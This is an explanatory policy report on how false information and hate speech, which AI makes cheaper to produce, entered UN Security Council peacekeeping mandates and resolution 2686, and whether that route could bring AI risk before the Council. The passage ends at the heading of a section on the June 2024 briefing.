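# AI-related harms in UN peacekeeping mandates as a way for AI risk to reach the Security Council

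## The Security Council, peacekeeping mandates and the terms of the question

The United Nations (UN) Security Council sends peacekeeping missions of soldiers, police and civilian staff to countries in conflict or emerging from it. A mission's mandate is the resolution that sets its tasks, and the Council usually renews it every year. Since the early 2020s the Council has addressed false information, hate speech and digital threats in several mandates, and in resolution 2686 (2023) it addressed hate speech as a general subject. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such material faster and cheaper to produce, so AI has entered the Council's work partly through its missions. Since 2023 the Council has also held meetings on AI itself. Because the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, people concerned with the risks of AI are interested in how a subject reaches it.

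### The Council and its powers

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. On most subjects, the General Assembly can only make recommendations.

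A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. The threat of a veto is often enough to stop a draft. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide from an independent research organisation in New York, describes a "hidden" veto, in which sponsors never table a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. Procedural decisions, such as whether to add an item to the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. A permanent member may therefore be unable to stop the Council from discussing a subject it dislikes, but it can still veto any resolution that mentions it.

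Most of the Council's powers come from two chapters of the Charter. Under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council may investigate a situation, urge the parties to negotiate and recommend terms. Chapter VII, on enforcement, covers sanctions and other measures short of force (Article 41) and military action (Article 42). Before using these measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Even then, according to the *Handbook*, a single resolution can contain both provisions that bind states, where the Council "decides" something, and recommendations, where it "calls upon" them to act.

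The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Council members decide politically what counts as one. Over the decades they have extended the term, unevenly, from wars between states to civil wars, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and disease. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes that the Council determined in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in Africa constituted a threat to international peace and security, but in 2020 described COVID-19 only as "likely to endanger" them. The weaker phrase echoes Chapter VI, which does not authorize enforcement. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that in practice nobody can separate the power to define a threat from the interests of the five states that can veto the definition. Nothing in the Charter's text would stop the Council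 from making an Article 39 determination about an AI system, but it would be difficult to find the votes.

### Texts and meetings, by weight

The Council's products and meetings differ in who must agree to them and what results from them. The table lists them from most to least weighty.

| Form | Whose agreement it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine members, with no veto | A formal decision, which can bind states |
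| Presidential statement | All 15 members | A formal decision, seldom with binding demands |
| Press statement | All 15 members | A political message without the status of a decision |
| Open debate | Members' agreement to hold it, or nine votes if they disagree on the agenda | Public speeches, also by states outside the Council, and an official record |
| Arria-formula meeting | Only the member or members that convene it | Discussion with outside speakers, and no decision |
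| Informal expert group | Only the members that take part | Briefings and non-binding recommendations, and no negotiated text |

This ranking reflects practice more than law. Sievers and Daws (2021), in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page of updates to their manual on Council procedure, argue that a decision's legal force depends on its content, not its format. In 2015, for instance, the Council used a presidential statement to demand that the armed group Boko Haram cease all hostilities. Members still put most mandatory provisions into resolutions because governments widely believe that resolutions carry more authority. A presidential statement can also be harder to obtain than a resolution, because any of the 15 members can block it, including an elected member with no veto. A resolution can pass with six members abstaining.

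New subjects tend to start in the formats near the bottom of the table, such as the Arria-formula meeting. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 invited Council members to the delegates' lounge to hear a Bosnian priest's account of the war, because no existing format allowed them to hear him. Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings specifically on technology since late 2016, nearly two-thirds of them in this format. A member can hold such a meeting even if others object, though those members may stay away.

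An informal expert group offers a more regular route to the Council. UN Women's *The Security Council’s Informal Expert Group on Women, Peace and Security* (2026) describes one that the Council agreed to convene in 2015. It meets up to nine times a year, usually to discuss a single country, and does not require all 15 members to attend. UN Women reports that 64 per cent of Council decisions from 2016 to 2024 referred to women or gender, up from 37 per cent between 2000 and 2015, and believes the group probably contributed. That is plausible, but comparing the two periods cannot separate the group's influence from that of other changes.

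### A mandate through its yearly cycle

Mandates, by contrast, return to the Council on a timetable. For example, Valentine Rugwabiza, head of the UN mission in the Central African Republic (MINUSCA), briefed the Council on 28 October 2025 on the mission's work, including protecting civilians and supporting elections. According to Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2025), France, the "penholder" (the member that leads the drafting) on the country, circulated a first draft the next day and held rounds of negotiation on 31 October and 5 November. The talks were more contentious than the previous year's and took place during a UN cash shortage.

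Once a penholder thinks a draft is ready, it normally gives members about 24 hours to raise last objections and then has the draft printed "in blue", the form in which the Council votes on it. According to the *Handbook*, France, Britain and the United States habitually agree on a text among themselves, then negotiate with China and Russia, and only then show it to the elected members. A small state with a new idea about digital threats may therefore first see the draft when there is little time left to change it.

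The Security Council adopted resolution 2800 on 13 November, about two weeks after the first draft. Fourteen members voted in favour and the United States abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Stabilization Mission in Central African Republic* (2025). The resolution extended the mission for a year with up to 14,046 military personnel. It also asked the Secretary-General for reports on 15 February, 15 June and 13 October 2026, according to Particle News' *Security Council extends MINUSCA through 2026, delays UNISFA decision*. The October report was due a month before the mandate expired, in time for the next negotiation.

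That negotiation, again under French leadership, ended on 12 November 2026, when the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2836 and extended the mission to 15 November 2027. The resolution lowers the ceilings to 12,000 military personnel and 2,265 police, leaving fewer people to carry out whatever tasks it sets. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026) puts the reductions at 2,046 military personnel and 734 police.

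Much of each year's mandate text carries over from the last. Diplomats call wording the Council has already adopted "agreed language", and drafters reuse it because it is easier to defend than a new phrase. Once a sentence on disinformation is in one mandate, a penholder can propose it again the next year or copy it into another mission's mandate. This repetition can keep a subject before the Council without a separate debate on whether it belongs there, though members can still negotiate the sentence out.

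### Host-state consent and the protection of civilians

A peacekeeping mission operates with the consent of its host government. France's draft of resolution 2800 (UN Security Council, *France*, 2025) reaffirmed the usual principles: consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence and defence of the mandate. The need for consent limits almost everything a mission does in practice, even where the Council has invoked Chapter VII. In June 2023 Mali's government told the UN mission there to leave, and the Council ended the mission's mandate the same month. A mission that publicly traces a false story to its host government also risks being told to leave.

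For most of peacekeeping's history, missions monitored ceasefires and stood between armies. Peacekeepers were present during the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995 and stopped neither. In September 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1265, its first thematic resolution (one on a general subject rather than a single country) on the protection of civilians in armed conflict. A month later, in resolution 1270, it authorised the new mission in Sierra Leone under Chapter VII to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence". This authority applied only within the mission's capabilities and areas of deployment, and the Council told the mission to take account of the Sierra Leonean government's responsibilities.

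The task then spread to most large missions and became a standing subject of Council debate. MINUSCA's *Mandate* lists it first among the mission's priorities, again without prejudice to the government's primary responsibility, and no longer uses the word "imminent". The wording still centres on physical violence. A mission that wants to act on online speech under this task, such as a rumour or an insult, has to show that the speech is likely to get somebody attacked. Speech that endangers the mission's own staff, or a peace process it supports, falls under separate tasks in the mandate.

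### False information, hate speech and information security

Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is false information that they spread to deceive or do harm. Hate speech, in the UN's 2019 working definition, attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity.

Suppose a mission's lorries are carrying food, and an armed group invents a story that they are carrying weapons to its enemies, hoping a crowd will stop the convoy. The group is spreading disinformation. A shopkeeper who believes the story and forwards it to relatives, perhaps in the same words, is spreading misinformation. Because the two differ only in intent, no software can reliably distinguish them using only the message. If a local preacher then calls the ethnic group living around the food depot vermin,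 that is hate speech, even if the preacher says nothing false about the lorries. A truthful newspaper report that a peacekeeper abused a local resident is none of these, however much it damages the mission.

The UN groups its response under the term "information integrity". UN Peacekeeping uses the term to mean an environment in which people have full freedom of expression and can find accurate, reliable information free from discrimination and hate. It distinguishes deliberate falsehoods about missions from legitimate criticism, which it says peacekeeping needs.

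Western states generally speak of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computer systems, networks and data from intrusion, disruption or destruction. Russia and China prefer "information security", a wider term that also covers the content people read. Security Council Report connects this wider usage with ideas of information sovereignty, under which the state regulates its own national information space. A false post on an undamaged network can therefore be an information-security problem without being a cybersecurity problem. Delegations in the Council can support the same sentence on "harmful information" while having different powers in mind, and a government that restricts its critics may use the wider reading to justify doing so.

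### Harm in conflict zones and broader AI risks

The AI dangers that come up in UN debates fall into two groups. The first group, conflict-zone harms, covers harm that AI or digital tools do to civilians, peacekeepers or peace processes in situations already before the Council. Examples would be a fabricated recording in which a force commander seems to order an attack on a village, or a flood of machine-written posts urging violence against a minority during an election that a mission is helping to secure. Many harms of this kind involve digital tools but show no sign of AI. In December 2022, for example, one peacekeeper died and three were injured in an attack at Aqibiyah, in southern Lebanon. UN Peacekeeping reports that a disinformation campaign preceded the attack but does not mention AI.

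Broader AI risks can arise without an existing conflict. Security Council Report's 2026 study includes the concern that AI could lower the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons, and the more extreme possibility of advanced systems that nobody can control or contain. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid in a country at peace is another example. No peacekeeping mission would be present in any of these cases, and there might be no host state to consent to one. The danger could begin in a laboratory or data centre in one of the Council's permanent members.

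Military AI can cause both conflict-zone harms and broader risks. An example of the first is software that selects the wrong houses as targets in a war on the Council's agenda. AI in nuclear command would be a broader risk if it left leaders less time to judge whether a warning was real, and that risk would exist in peacetime as well as in war. A Council text about the use of AI weapons in one war might set a precedent for addressing the general problem, or it might have no effect on it.

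AI can reach the Council by an operational route, through mission mandates and peacekeeping guidance, or by a direct route, through meetings and texts on AI or technology as a subject in itself. Two debates in 2021 suggest why the operational route attracts attention. In June, Estonia held the Council's first formal meeting on cybersecurity, an open debate that ended without a formal outcome. In August, India held a debate on technology and peacekeeping, and the Council adopted a presidential statement. Umayam and Niederberger (2024), in *Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)*, a study carried out mainly in 2022, count that statement as the only formal outcome with an explicit focus on information and communication technology. Two debates are thin evidence, and India's topic was easier partly because members had only to agree that peacekeepers should have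 better tools.

The question is therefore whether the Council can come to treat a subject as a danger in general after first taking it up as a danger to missions. Evidence of this would have to include a Council text on AI that applied where there was no mission and no armed conflict. The strongest such text would be an Article 39 determination. More frequent mention of AI in mandates would not be enough.

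## How false information and hate speech entered mission mandates

The Council's early clauses on dangerous speech concerned radio and television and appeared in sanctions resolutions. In resolution 1572 of November 2004, it demanded an end to broadcasts in Côte d'Ivoire that incited hatred and violence. According to Security Council Report, the Council also made public incitement a ground for sanctions against individuals. A committee of Council members can list a person on such a ground, and every UN member must then apply the penalties, usually a travel ban and an asset freeze.

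In resolution 2206 (2015), the Council condemned the use of the media in South Sudan to spread hate speech and incite violence, and set up a sanctions committee for the country. By 2023, the experts assisting the committee were reporting on cyber incidents and the online harassment of journalists and activists.

In both countries the Council was concerned about speech that turned people against one another. Since 2022, the clauses it has written into mission mandates have more often dealt with false stories that make people hostile to the mission.

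### Brazil's statement and the clauses of 2022 to 2024

On 12 July 2022 the Council adopted a presidential statement on strategic communications that Brazil had proposed (S/PRST/2022/5). Strategic communications are the planned use of radio, social media, press work and local meetings to explain what a mission is doing. The Council described them as important for carrying out mandates and linked them to misinformation and disinformation that damage a mission's credibility, the consent it depends on or the safety of its staff. By agreeing to the statement, China, Russia and the United States all accepted that false information was a problem for peacekeeping.

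At least one of the mandate clauses is older than this statement, although Security Council Report presents them as following from it. The older clause is in resolution 2630, on the disputed Abyei area between Sudan and South Sudan, which the Council adopted on 12 May 2022, two months before the statement. Brazil's initiative therefore spread an existing practice. It gave drafters agreed language about missions in general, and by the end of the year the Council had put similar clauses into the mandates for Lebanon, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

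The table lists the main texts in order, including the later ones on South Sudan and Abyei.

| Date | Text | Subject | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2004 | Resolution 1572 | Côte d'Ivoire | Demanded an end to inciting broadcasts and made incitement a ground for sanctions |
| 2015 | Resolution 2206 | South Sudan | Condemned the use of the media for hate speech and incitement |
| May 2022 | Resolution 2630 | Abyei | Gave the mission a task |
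| July 2022 | S/PRST/2022/5 | All missions | Stressed strategic communications |
| Aug 2022 | Resolution 2650 | Lebanon | Gave the mission a task |
| Nov 2022 | Resolution 2659 | Central African Republic | Gave the mission a task |
| Dec 2022 | Resolution 2666 | DRC | Gave the mission a task |
| June 2023 | Resolution 2690 | Mali | Gave the mission a task for its withdrawal |
| Dec 2023 | Resolution 2717 | DRC | Gave the mission a task linked to its withdrawal from one province |
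| 2024 | Resolution 2723 | Cyprus | Asked the mission to strengthen existing work |
| Apr 2024 | Resolution 2729 | South Sudan | Called on the parties and the government, and gave the mission a task on hate speech |
| 2024 | Resolution 2730 | Humanitarian and UN staff | Condemned disinformation and incitement against them |
| July 2024 | Resolution 2743 | Haiti | Gave the mission a task |
| May 2025 | Resolution 2779 | South Sudan | Kept the 2024 clauses but changed the words for false information |
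| Nov 2025 | Resolution 2802 | Abyei | Stressed the need to counter false information |
| Apr 2026 | Resolution 2820 | South Sudan | Gave the mission a task on false information and dropped the calls on others |

From 2022 onwards, the Council told missions in Abyei, Lebanon, the Central African Republic, the DRC and Haiti to improve their strategic communications and counter disinformation. According to Security Council Report, the Council was particularly concerned about campaigns that undermine the protection of civilians, political processes, a mission's mandate or the safety of UN personnel.

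Two of the missions differ from the rest. The one in Haiti is a political office without troops, so the wording has spread beyond peacekeeping in the strict sense. The peacekeepers in Cyprus patrol a buffer zone on an island where large-scale fighting ended decades ago. The Council asked them to strengthen their existing efforts to monitor and counter misinformation and disinformation, so they had begun this work before the request.

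In Mali and the DRC, the Council was planning for peacekeepers to leave. It included the Mali clause in the resolution that ended the mission there, when false stories could endanger both civilians and departing UN staff. Six months later it adopted a similar clause for the withdrawal of peacekeepers from South Kivu, a province in the eastern DRC. Such clauses do not last long, because no mission remains to carry them out.

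The Council has also dealt with false information in thematic resolutions, including resolution 2686 on tolerance and conflict. In resolution 2730 (2024), it condemned disinformation, information manipulation and incitement to violence against humanitarian and UN personnel. This condemnation applies more widely than any mission mandate, since aid workers operate in many countries without a peacekeeping mission. However, Security Council Report notes that the Council did not explicitly link the passage to digital technology.

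### What the clauses require, and of whom

The Security Council can direct a clause on false information or hate speech at the people who spread it, at the mission, or at the officials who report back to the Council. The Council asks little of the spreaders. In one paragraph of *Resolution 2729 (2024)*, on South Sudan, it "demands" that the parties end the fighting and refrain from violence against civilians, but only "calls upon" them to refrain from incitement and from misinformation and disinformation campaigns.

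The Council adopted the whole resolution under Chapter VII, and governments commonly treat a demand in such a text as binding. A call is only a recommendation, so a militia commander who invented a story about the UN mission would not breach any obligation under that clause. The Council also used "call" when it asked South Sudan's government to condemn and counter growing hate speech.

Tasks, by contrast, are binding on the mission. In the same resolution, the Council "decides" that the UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) "shall have" a mandate that includes monitoring, investigating and reporting on hate speech and incitement to violence. The head of the mission has no authority to drop that work but can assign few staff to it, and the Council also ordered the mission to put the protection of civilians first when allocating resources. The South Sudan clauses on speech do not authorize the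 mission to take stations off the air or remove online posts, and they place no duty on social media companies.

In South Sudan, the UN mission (UNMISS) must report on the incidents it investigates. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2820 (2026)*, the mission's latest mandate, also asks the Secretary-General for a written report every 90 days on subjects including human-rights monitoring and the implementation of the mandate. These reports could include findings about false information, although the Council did not specifically request them.

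The oldest clause in the table is the most forceful, because in 2004 the Council combined a demand with the threat of sanctions. A more limited form of that threat remains in South Sudan, where the Council warned in resolution 2729 that people responsible for, or complicit in, attacks on UNMISS staff and premises may qualify for sanctions. Someone whose false story sent a crowd to a UN base could perhaps count as complicit, but the legal ground for sanctions would be the attack, and the story would be evidence of that person's part in it.

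### South Sudan and the change of wording in 2025

The Council adopted resolution 2729 on 29 April 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UN Mission in South Sudan* (2024). The Council referred to false information twice in the preamble, where it said that South Sudan's elections should be "undisturbed by disinformation and other forms of information manipulation", and again in its call on the parties. It referred to hate speech in the mission's tasks and in its call on the government.

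A year later the United States, the penholder on South Sudan, proposed removing the references to misinformation and disinformation. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025) describes the negotiations. The American draft of 17 April 2025 also replaced "climate change" with phrases such as "environmental change" and removed several references to gender. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Slovenia, South Korea and the United Kingdom worked to keep the previously agreed language on all these subjects. Algeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Guyana, which negotiated as a group, specifically opposed removing the references to misinformation and disinformation.

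On 30 April the Council extended the old mandate for nine days to allow more time for talks. The United States circulated three revised drafts before putting a fourth in blue on 7 May. By then it had restored the previous wording on climate change and most of the wording on gender, but not the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation". In an apparent compromise, the text used "false and falsified information" instead. The Council adopted it on 8 May as resolution 2779, with 12 votes in favour and China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining.

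Security Council Report later attributed changes of this kind to the priorities of the current US administration. Domestic politics is a likely explanation for this one. On 20 January 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation and disinformation. Both words had become associated with censorship in Washington, and the American delegation was willing to keep the subject once those words were removed.

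The United States raised the objection, and its European allies were among those resisting it, whereas Council debates on information usually divide Western states from Russia and China. China did call resolution 2779 "neither objective nor balanced", but its complaint was that the resolution treated South Sudan's government harshly and neglected the country's economic troubles.

The new wording changed the meaning less than the quarrel suggests. "False and falsified information" means about the same as misinformation and disinformation, which together cover all false information. "Falsified" seems to refer to altered or forged material, such as a doctored photograph. The adopted draft, published as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2025), also differs from the 2024 text in other respects. The parties are to refrain from spreading information "undermining UNMISS", whereas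 the older call concerned campaigns "aimed at UNMISS". The new wording depends more on the information's effect and less on its target, and it covers even a single post.

Since 2025 the South Sudan text has had no equivalent for the older phrase "other forms of information manipulation", which could include true material spread dishonestly. For example, someone could use thousands of fake accounts to make a real but minor grievance against the mission look like a national uproar. The newer wording does not cover such a campaign unless the fake accounts themselves count as falsified information.

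### The 2026 renewal

The same dispute arose again in April 2026. On 17 April, the United States told the Council that it would not support a mandate that preserved the status quo, and it circulated a much shorter draft to all members. According to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026), some members, including the Council's four EU members (Denmark, France, Greece and Latvia), asked to restore the earlier references to misinformation and disinformation. The United States refused but conceded other points, reinstating the mission's advisers on gender and on the protection of women and children. The Council adopted resolution 2820 on 30 April by 13 votes, with China and Russia abstaining.

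In 2025, opponents of change could cite the mandate then in force as agreed language. In 2026, the mandate in force already contained the American phrase, so members who wanted the older wording were now asking for a change.

The three South Sudan mandates compare as follows.

| Part of the text | Resolution 2729 (2024) | Resolution 2779 (2025) | Resolution 2820 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble on peace and elections | "disinformation and other forms of information manipulation" | "false and falsified information" | No mention |
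| Call on the parties | No "misinformation and disinformation campaigns aimed at UNMISS" | No "false and falsified information undermining UNMISS" | No mention |
| Call on the government | Condemn and counter hate speech | Condemn and counter hate speech | No mention |
| Task for the mission | Investigate hate speech and incitement to violence | Investigate hate speech and incitement to violence | Investigate "intentional dissemination of false and falsified information" and incitement to violence |

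The Council moved false information from the preamble and the call on the parties into the mission's tasks. This strengthened the language in one respect, because an instruction to UNMISS is binding, unlike a call on the parties. But the Council no longer makes even a recommendation to the people who spread false stories. It may have dropped the call more to shorten the resolution than because of any view about speech, since the official text shrank from 13 pages in 2024 to seven.

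The term "hate speech" has been removed entirely. The preacher in the food-convoy example said nothing false, so UNMISS would no longer have a specific task to investigate the sermon unless it amounted to incitement to violence. The mission might still record the sermon under its general duty to monitor human-rights abuses. Security Council Report's account of the negotiations covers the argument over misinformation and disinformation but not the removal of "hate speech".

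The new task is also ambiguous. "Intentional dissemination" may mean spreading a story one knows to be false, which is close to disinformation. It may instead mean choosing to pass a story on, which would include the shopkeeper who forwarded the rumour about the lorries in good faith. The sentence also mentions violence against civilians and UNMISS, and it is unclear whether the false information must concern one of them. The mission's human-rights staff will have to settle these points.

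They will have fewer resources to do so. By April 2026 a UN-wide financial crisis had reduced the mission to 8,989 military personnel, out of 17,000 authorised, and the Council lowered the ceiling to 12,500. Security Council Report says the cuts had already significantly limited human-rights monitoring and contact with communities, both of which an investigation into a rumour would need.

### Whether the new wording spread

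The phrase reappeared in November 2025 in the mandate of the UN Interim Security Force for Abyei. In *Resolution 2802 (2025)*, the Security Council emphasised the need to "promote information integrity and counter dissemination of false and falsified information" through local communications, and tied this work to the recommendations of the Secretary-General's strategic review. The Council had requested a review of the mission in 2024, according to the UN's *Letter dated 18 August 2025 from the Secretary-General*.

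The clause is in the paragraph on the protection of civilians, beside early warning and contact with local communities. The Council was therefore treating false information as a danger to residents as well as a threat to the mission's reputation. "Emphasising the need" for something is weaker than deciding that a mission shall do it, even in a resolution that renews a mandate under Chapter VII. The text also keeps the UN's own term, "information integrity", so American objections to "misinformation" and "disinformation" evidently did not extend to it.

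But the United States drafted this mandate too. Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025) identifies the United States as the penholder and says it circulated the first draft on 3 November and held one round of negotiations two days later. The United Nations' *(Resumed) Sudan and South Sudan* (2025) records that the vote was again 12 in favour, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining.

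Security Council Report's wider study of technology, published in March 2026, also mentions a shift in wording in some recent mandates, citing South Sudan in 2025 and Abyei. The United States is the penholder for both, so the two texts show a consistent American preference but are poor evidence that the Council as a whole has abandoned the older terms. Better evidence of a general change would be the new wording appearing in a mandate that another member drafts, such as the French text on the Central African Republic.

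### Whether any mandate names artificial intelligence

An annex to the same Security Council Report study collects agreed language on technology from Council texts since 2001. No entry contains the words "artificial intelligence". The nearest expressions are "emerging technologies" and "new and emerging technologies", both from resolutions on terrorism.

The annex is preliminary and far from complete, so it could have missed a reference to AI. It includes the South Sudan clauses of 2024 and 2025 but leaves out those for Abyei, Lebanon, Cyprus and several other missions, even though the study discusses them elsewhere. The clauses on false information in resolutions 2729, 2779 and 2802 do not mention AI either, nor does resolution 2820, which the Council adopted a month after the study came out. In the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, Burundi was still urging members to add an AI dimension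 to the mandates of peace operations. As of spring 2026, probably no mandate mentioned AI.

The Council has no rule against naming a technology in a mandate. In resolution 2098 (2013), it specified that the mission in the DRC should use unmanned aerial systems, or drones, to watch for arms crossing the eastern border. It named drones because the mission was going to use them. Resolution 2820 has a similar but vaguer passage, in which the Council asks UNMISS to consider how it can "leverage technology" to protect civilians and gather information more efficiently.

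The South Sudan mandate has become less specific about technology as a threat. In 2024 and 2025, the Council's call on the parties contained the words "including through social media", but the Council dropped the entire call in 2026. The mandate now describes technology as an aid to the mission and no longer links false information to any digital medium.

The general wording has a practical advantage. If somebody cloned a force commander's voice and circulated a fake order to attack a village, UNMISS could investigate under its current task without proving what software produced the recording. But the same wording gives investigators no particular reason to find out, so a mission could carry out the task in full and report every incident to New York without recording whether AI was involved.

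## Resolution 2686 on tolerance, hate speech and conflict

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2686 on 14 June 2023, stating that hate speech, racism and extremism can contribute to armed conflict anywhere. The resolution recommended action to all states and asked every UN mission to monitor hate speech, whereas each mandate clause on false information applies to a single mission. A government that wanted a similar resolution on AI-generated propaganda would probably start from this text.

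### A resolution that began with religion

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom drafted the resolution together, and both approached its subject through religion. The UAE had been promoting "human fraternity", its term for religious tolerance and dialogue, since at least 2019. That year it hosted a meeting that led to a joint declaration by Pope Francis and the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, a senior Sunni Muslim authority in Egypt. In 2020 the UAE and three other Arab states persuaded the General Assembly to create an International Day of Human Fraternity.

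Britain wanted to protect religious minorities. According to an article in Seen & Unseen (2023) by the leader of a review of British policy on the subject, the review recommended seeking a Council resolution, but experts later doubted Britain could get one. Britain held an Arria-formula meeting on religion and conflict in March 2021 and seems to have shown the other permanent members a draft resolution. The experts' doubts were reasonable, because Britain apparently shelved the draft after at least one permanent member objected. Security Council Report's *Briefing on “The Values of Human Fraternity”* (2023) gives this history and describes the negotiations that followed.

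The UAE, then an elected member, held the Council's rotating monthly presidency in June 2023. The two sponsors circulated a first draft on 16 May. After two rounds of negotiation, they put a revised version "under silence" until 5 June, so it would count as agreed unless a member objected by then. France and Switzerland objected jointly, and the United States objected separately. The sponsors tried again on 12 June, and France and Switzerland objected again. After further changes, the sponsors put the text "in blue", meaning it was ready for a vote, on the evening of 13 June. The Council voted the next day, 29 days after the first draft.

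Much of the argument was about the resolution's scope, which widened from mainly religious intolerance in the early drafts to hate speech and discrimination in general. Ecuador, France, Malta and Switzerland wanted the Council to address discrimination beyond religion, with stronger language on human rights and women. China and Russia opposed that language, and at one stage Russia asked the sponsors to delete all of it, but the sponsors gradually strengthened it. They also removed almost every reference to "human fraternity", partly because some members did not want to endorse the 2019 declaration, which condemns abortion.

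The sponsors wanted the Secretary-General to report every year, arguing that regular information about hate speech would help the Council prevent conflict. Some members worried about the cost, and others saw no need for periodic reports. The sponsors accepted a single oral briefing within a year as a compromise.

### What the Council adopted

A UN Security Council resolution opens with a preamble that gives the Council's reasons and concerns, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that contain its recommendations, requests and decisions. The table lists the passages of *Resolution 2686 (2023)* most relevant to false information and hate speech.

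| Place in the text | Verb | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "Expressing deep concern" | No one in particular | Violence fuelled by hate speech, misinformation and disinformation, including through social media |
| Paragraph 1 | "Recognizes" | No one in particular | Hate speech, racism, other intolerance and acts of extremism can contribute to driving conflict |
| Paragraph 2 | "Urges" | States and international organisations | Publicly condemn violence, hate speech and extremism motivated by discrimination |
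| Paragraph 3 | "Encourages" | Community leaders, media, social media platforms and others | Speak out against hate speech and address it where it leads to or worsens armed conflict |
| Paragraph 10 | "Condemns" | No one in particular | Misinformation, disinformation and incitement meant to harm peacekeeping operations |
| Paragraph 11 | "Requests" | Peacekeeping and political missions | Monitor hate speech, racism and acts of extremism, and cover them in regular reports |
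| Paragraph 16 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Give one oral briefing by 14 June 2024 and warn the Council swiftly of threats |

Resolution 2686 gave states no new obligations. None of its 16 operative paragraphs begins with "decides" or "demands", and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII or make an Article 39 determination. A United Nations (2023) review of that month's decisions labels a resolution on the Libyan arms embargo as a Chapter VII text but does not give resolution 2686 that label. In paragraph 6 the Council reaffirmed that states must respect human rights, but they already had that duty.

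The two requests carry more weight because the Council addressed them to the UN's own officials. Under Article 98 of the Charter, the Secretary-General must perform the functions the Council entrusts to the office. A mission cannot ignore paragraph 11, although the words "within their respective mandates" limit what it must do.

Paragraph 11 also leaves out false information. The Council condemned misinformation and disinformation against peacekeepers in paragraph 10, but in paragraph 11 it asked missions to monitor only hate speech, racism and acts of extremism. Paragraph 11 would not require a mission to record the invented story about weapons in the food lorries unless the story also attacked an ethnic or religious group. Paragraph 10 would cover the story if whoever invented it meant to stop the mission doing its work, but it would not cover the shopkeeper who passed the story on in good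 faith, because the Council condemned false information only when it is intended to harm a mission.

The resolution does not mention artificial intelligence, algorithms or automated accounts, and it does not use the words "technology" or "digital". It refers to social media twice in the preamble and once in paragraph 3, where the Council "encourages" the platforms to act alongside religious leaders and newspapers. The Council did not require technology companies to remove posts, label synthetic material or share data with a mission, and it did not ask governments to require this. When the Council adopted the resolution, ChatGPT had been available to the public for more than six months, and Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI five weeks later. British diplomats were probably preparing for that meeting while they negotiated this text, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely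 to explain the omission. The drafters were writing about prejudice and treated social media as one of the places where people express it.

### The dispute over "extremism"

The longest-running objection was to the sponsors' use of "extremism" instead of "violent extremism", the usual term in UN texts. Brazil, France, Malta, Switzerland and the United States argued during the negotiations that the broader term could help governments punish people for their opinions. The sponsors replied that they wanted to address extremism before it turned violent, by promoting tolerance, and that adding "violent" would defeat this purpose.

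Both sides had a point. Prevention has to begin before violence does. But once the definition of extremism no longer requires violence, governments will usually be the ones deciding which peaceful opinions are extreme.

The sponsors left out "violent" before "extremism" and used other phrases to qualify the term. In paragraph 3, for example, the Council referred to extremism that "leads to or exacerbates armed conflict". The qualification is weaker in paragraph 7, where the Council encouraged states to develop strategies against extremism that "infringes upon human rights and harms social cohesion". A government could apply that description to a movement with no connection to violence or conflict.

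At least one member also objected that the draft language on hate speech fell below the standard for freedom of expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that allows limits on speech only where they are lawful and necessary for certain purposes. The sponsors added a reference to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects free expression but is not a treaty. After the last objection from France and Switzerland, they also inserted "the right to freedom of expression" into paragraph 2. They did not add a reference to the Covenant, possibly in part because the UAE and China are not parties to it.

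France and Switzerland voted for the resolution but criticised it in their explanations of vote. France called the resolution's conception of extremism "potentially liberticide" (destructive of freedom) and found the text too weak on human rights. According to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2686 (2023)* (2023), the French ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, also said that religious questions had no place in the Council. Adrian Hauri of Switzerland said that "extremism" should describe actions and not ideas, and regretted that the text did not include the Covenant. Malta said it would read "extremism" as violent extremism conducive to terrorism. The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said the text did not alter the principle that states must protect even opinions that others call extreme.

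James Kariuki of the United Kingdom, speaking for the sponsors, answered that the text made clear that all efforts against incitement and extremism must comply with human rights law. He read the text correctly, but this reminder is unlikely to restrain a government that already ignores human rights law.

*New UN Security Council Resolution on “Human Fraternity” Raises Human Rights Concerns*, a commentary on the law and policy website Just Security, reports that the UAE, one of the resolution's sponsors, was still holding at least 60 rights defenders and dissidents as a continuing "terrorist threat", many of them past the end of their sentences. The commentary bases its prediction of misuse on how governments apply their own laws, and does not identify any government that had relied on resolution 2686.

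### The briefing of June 2024

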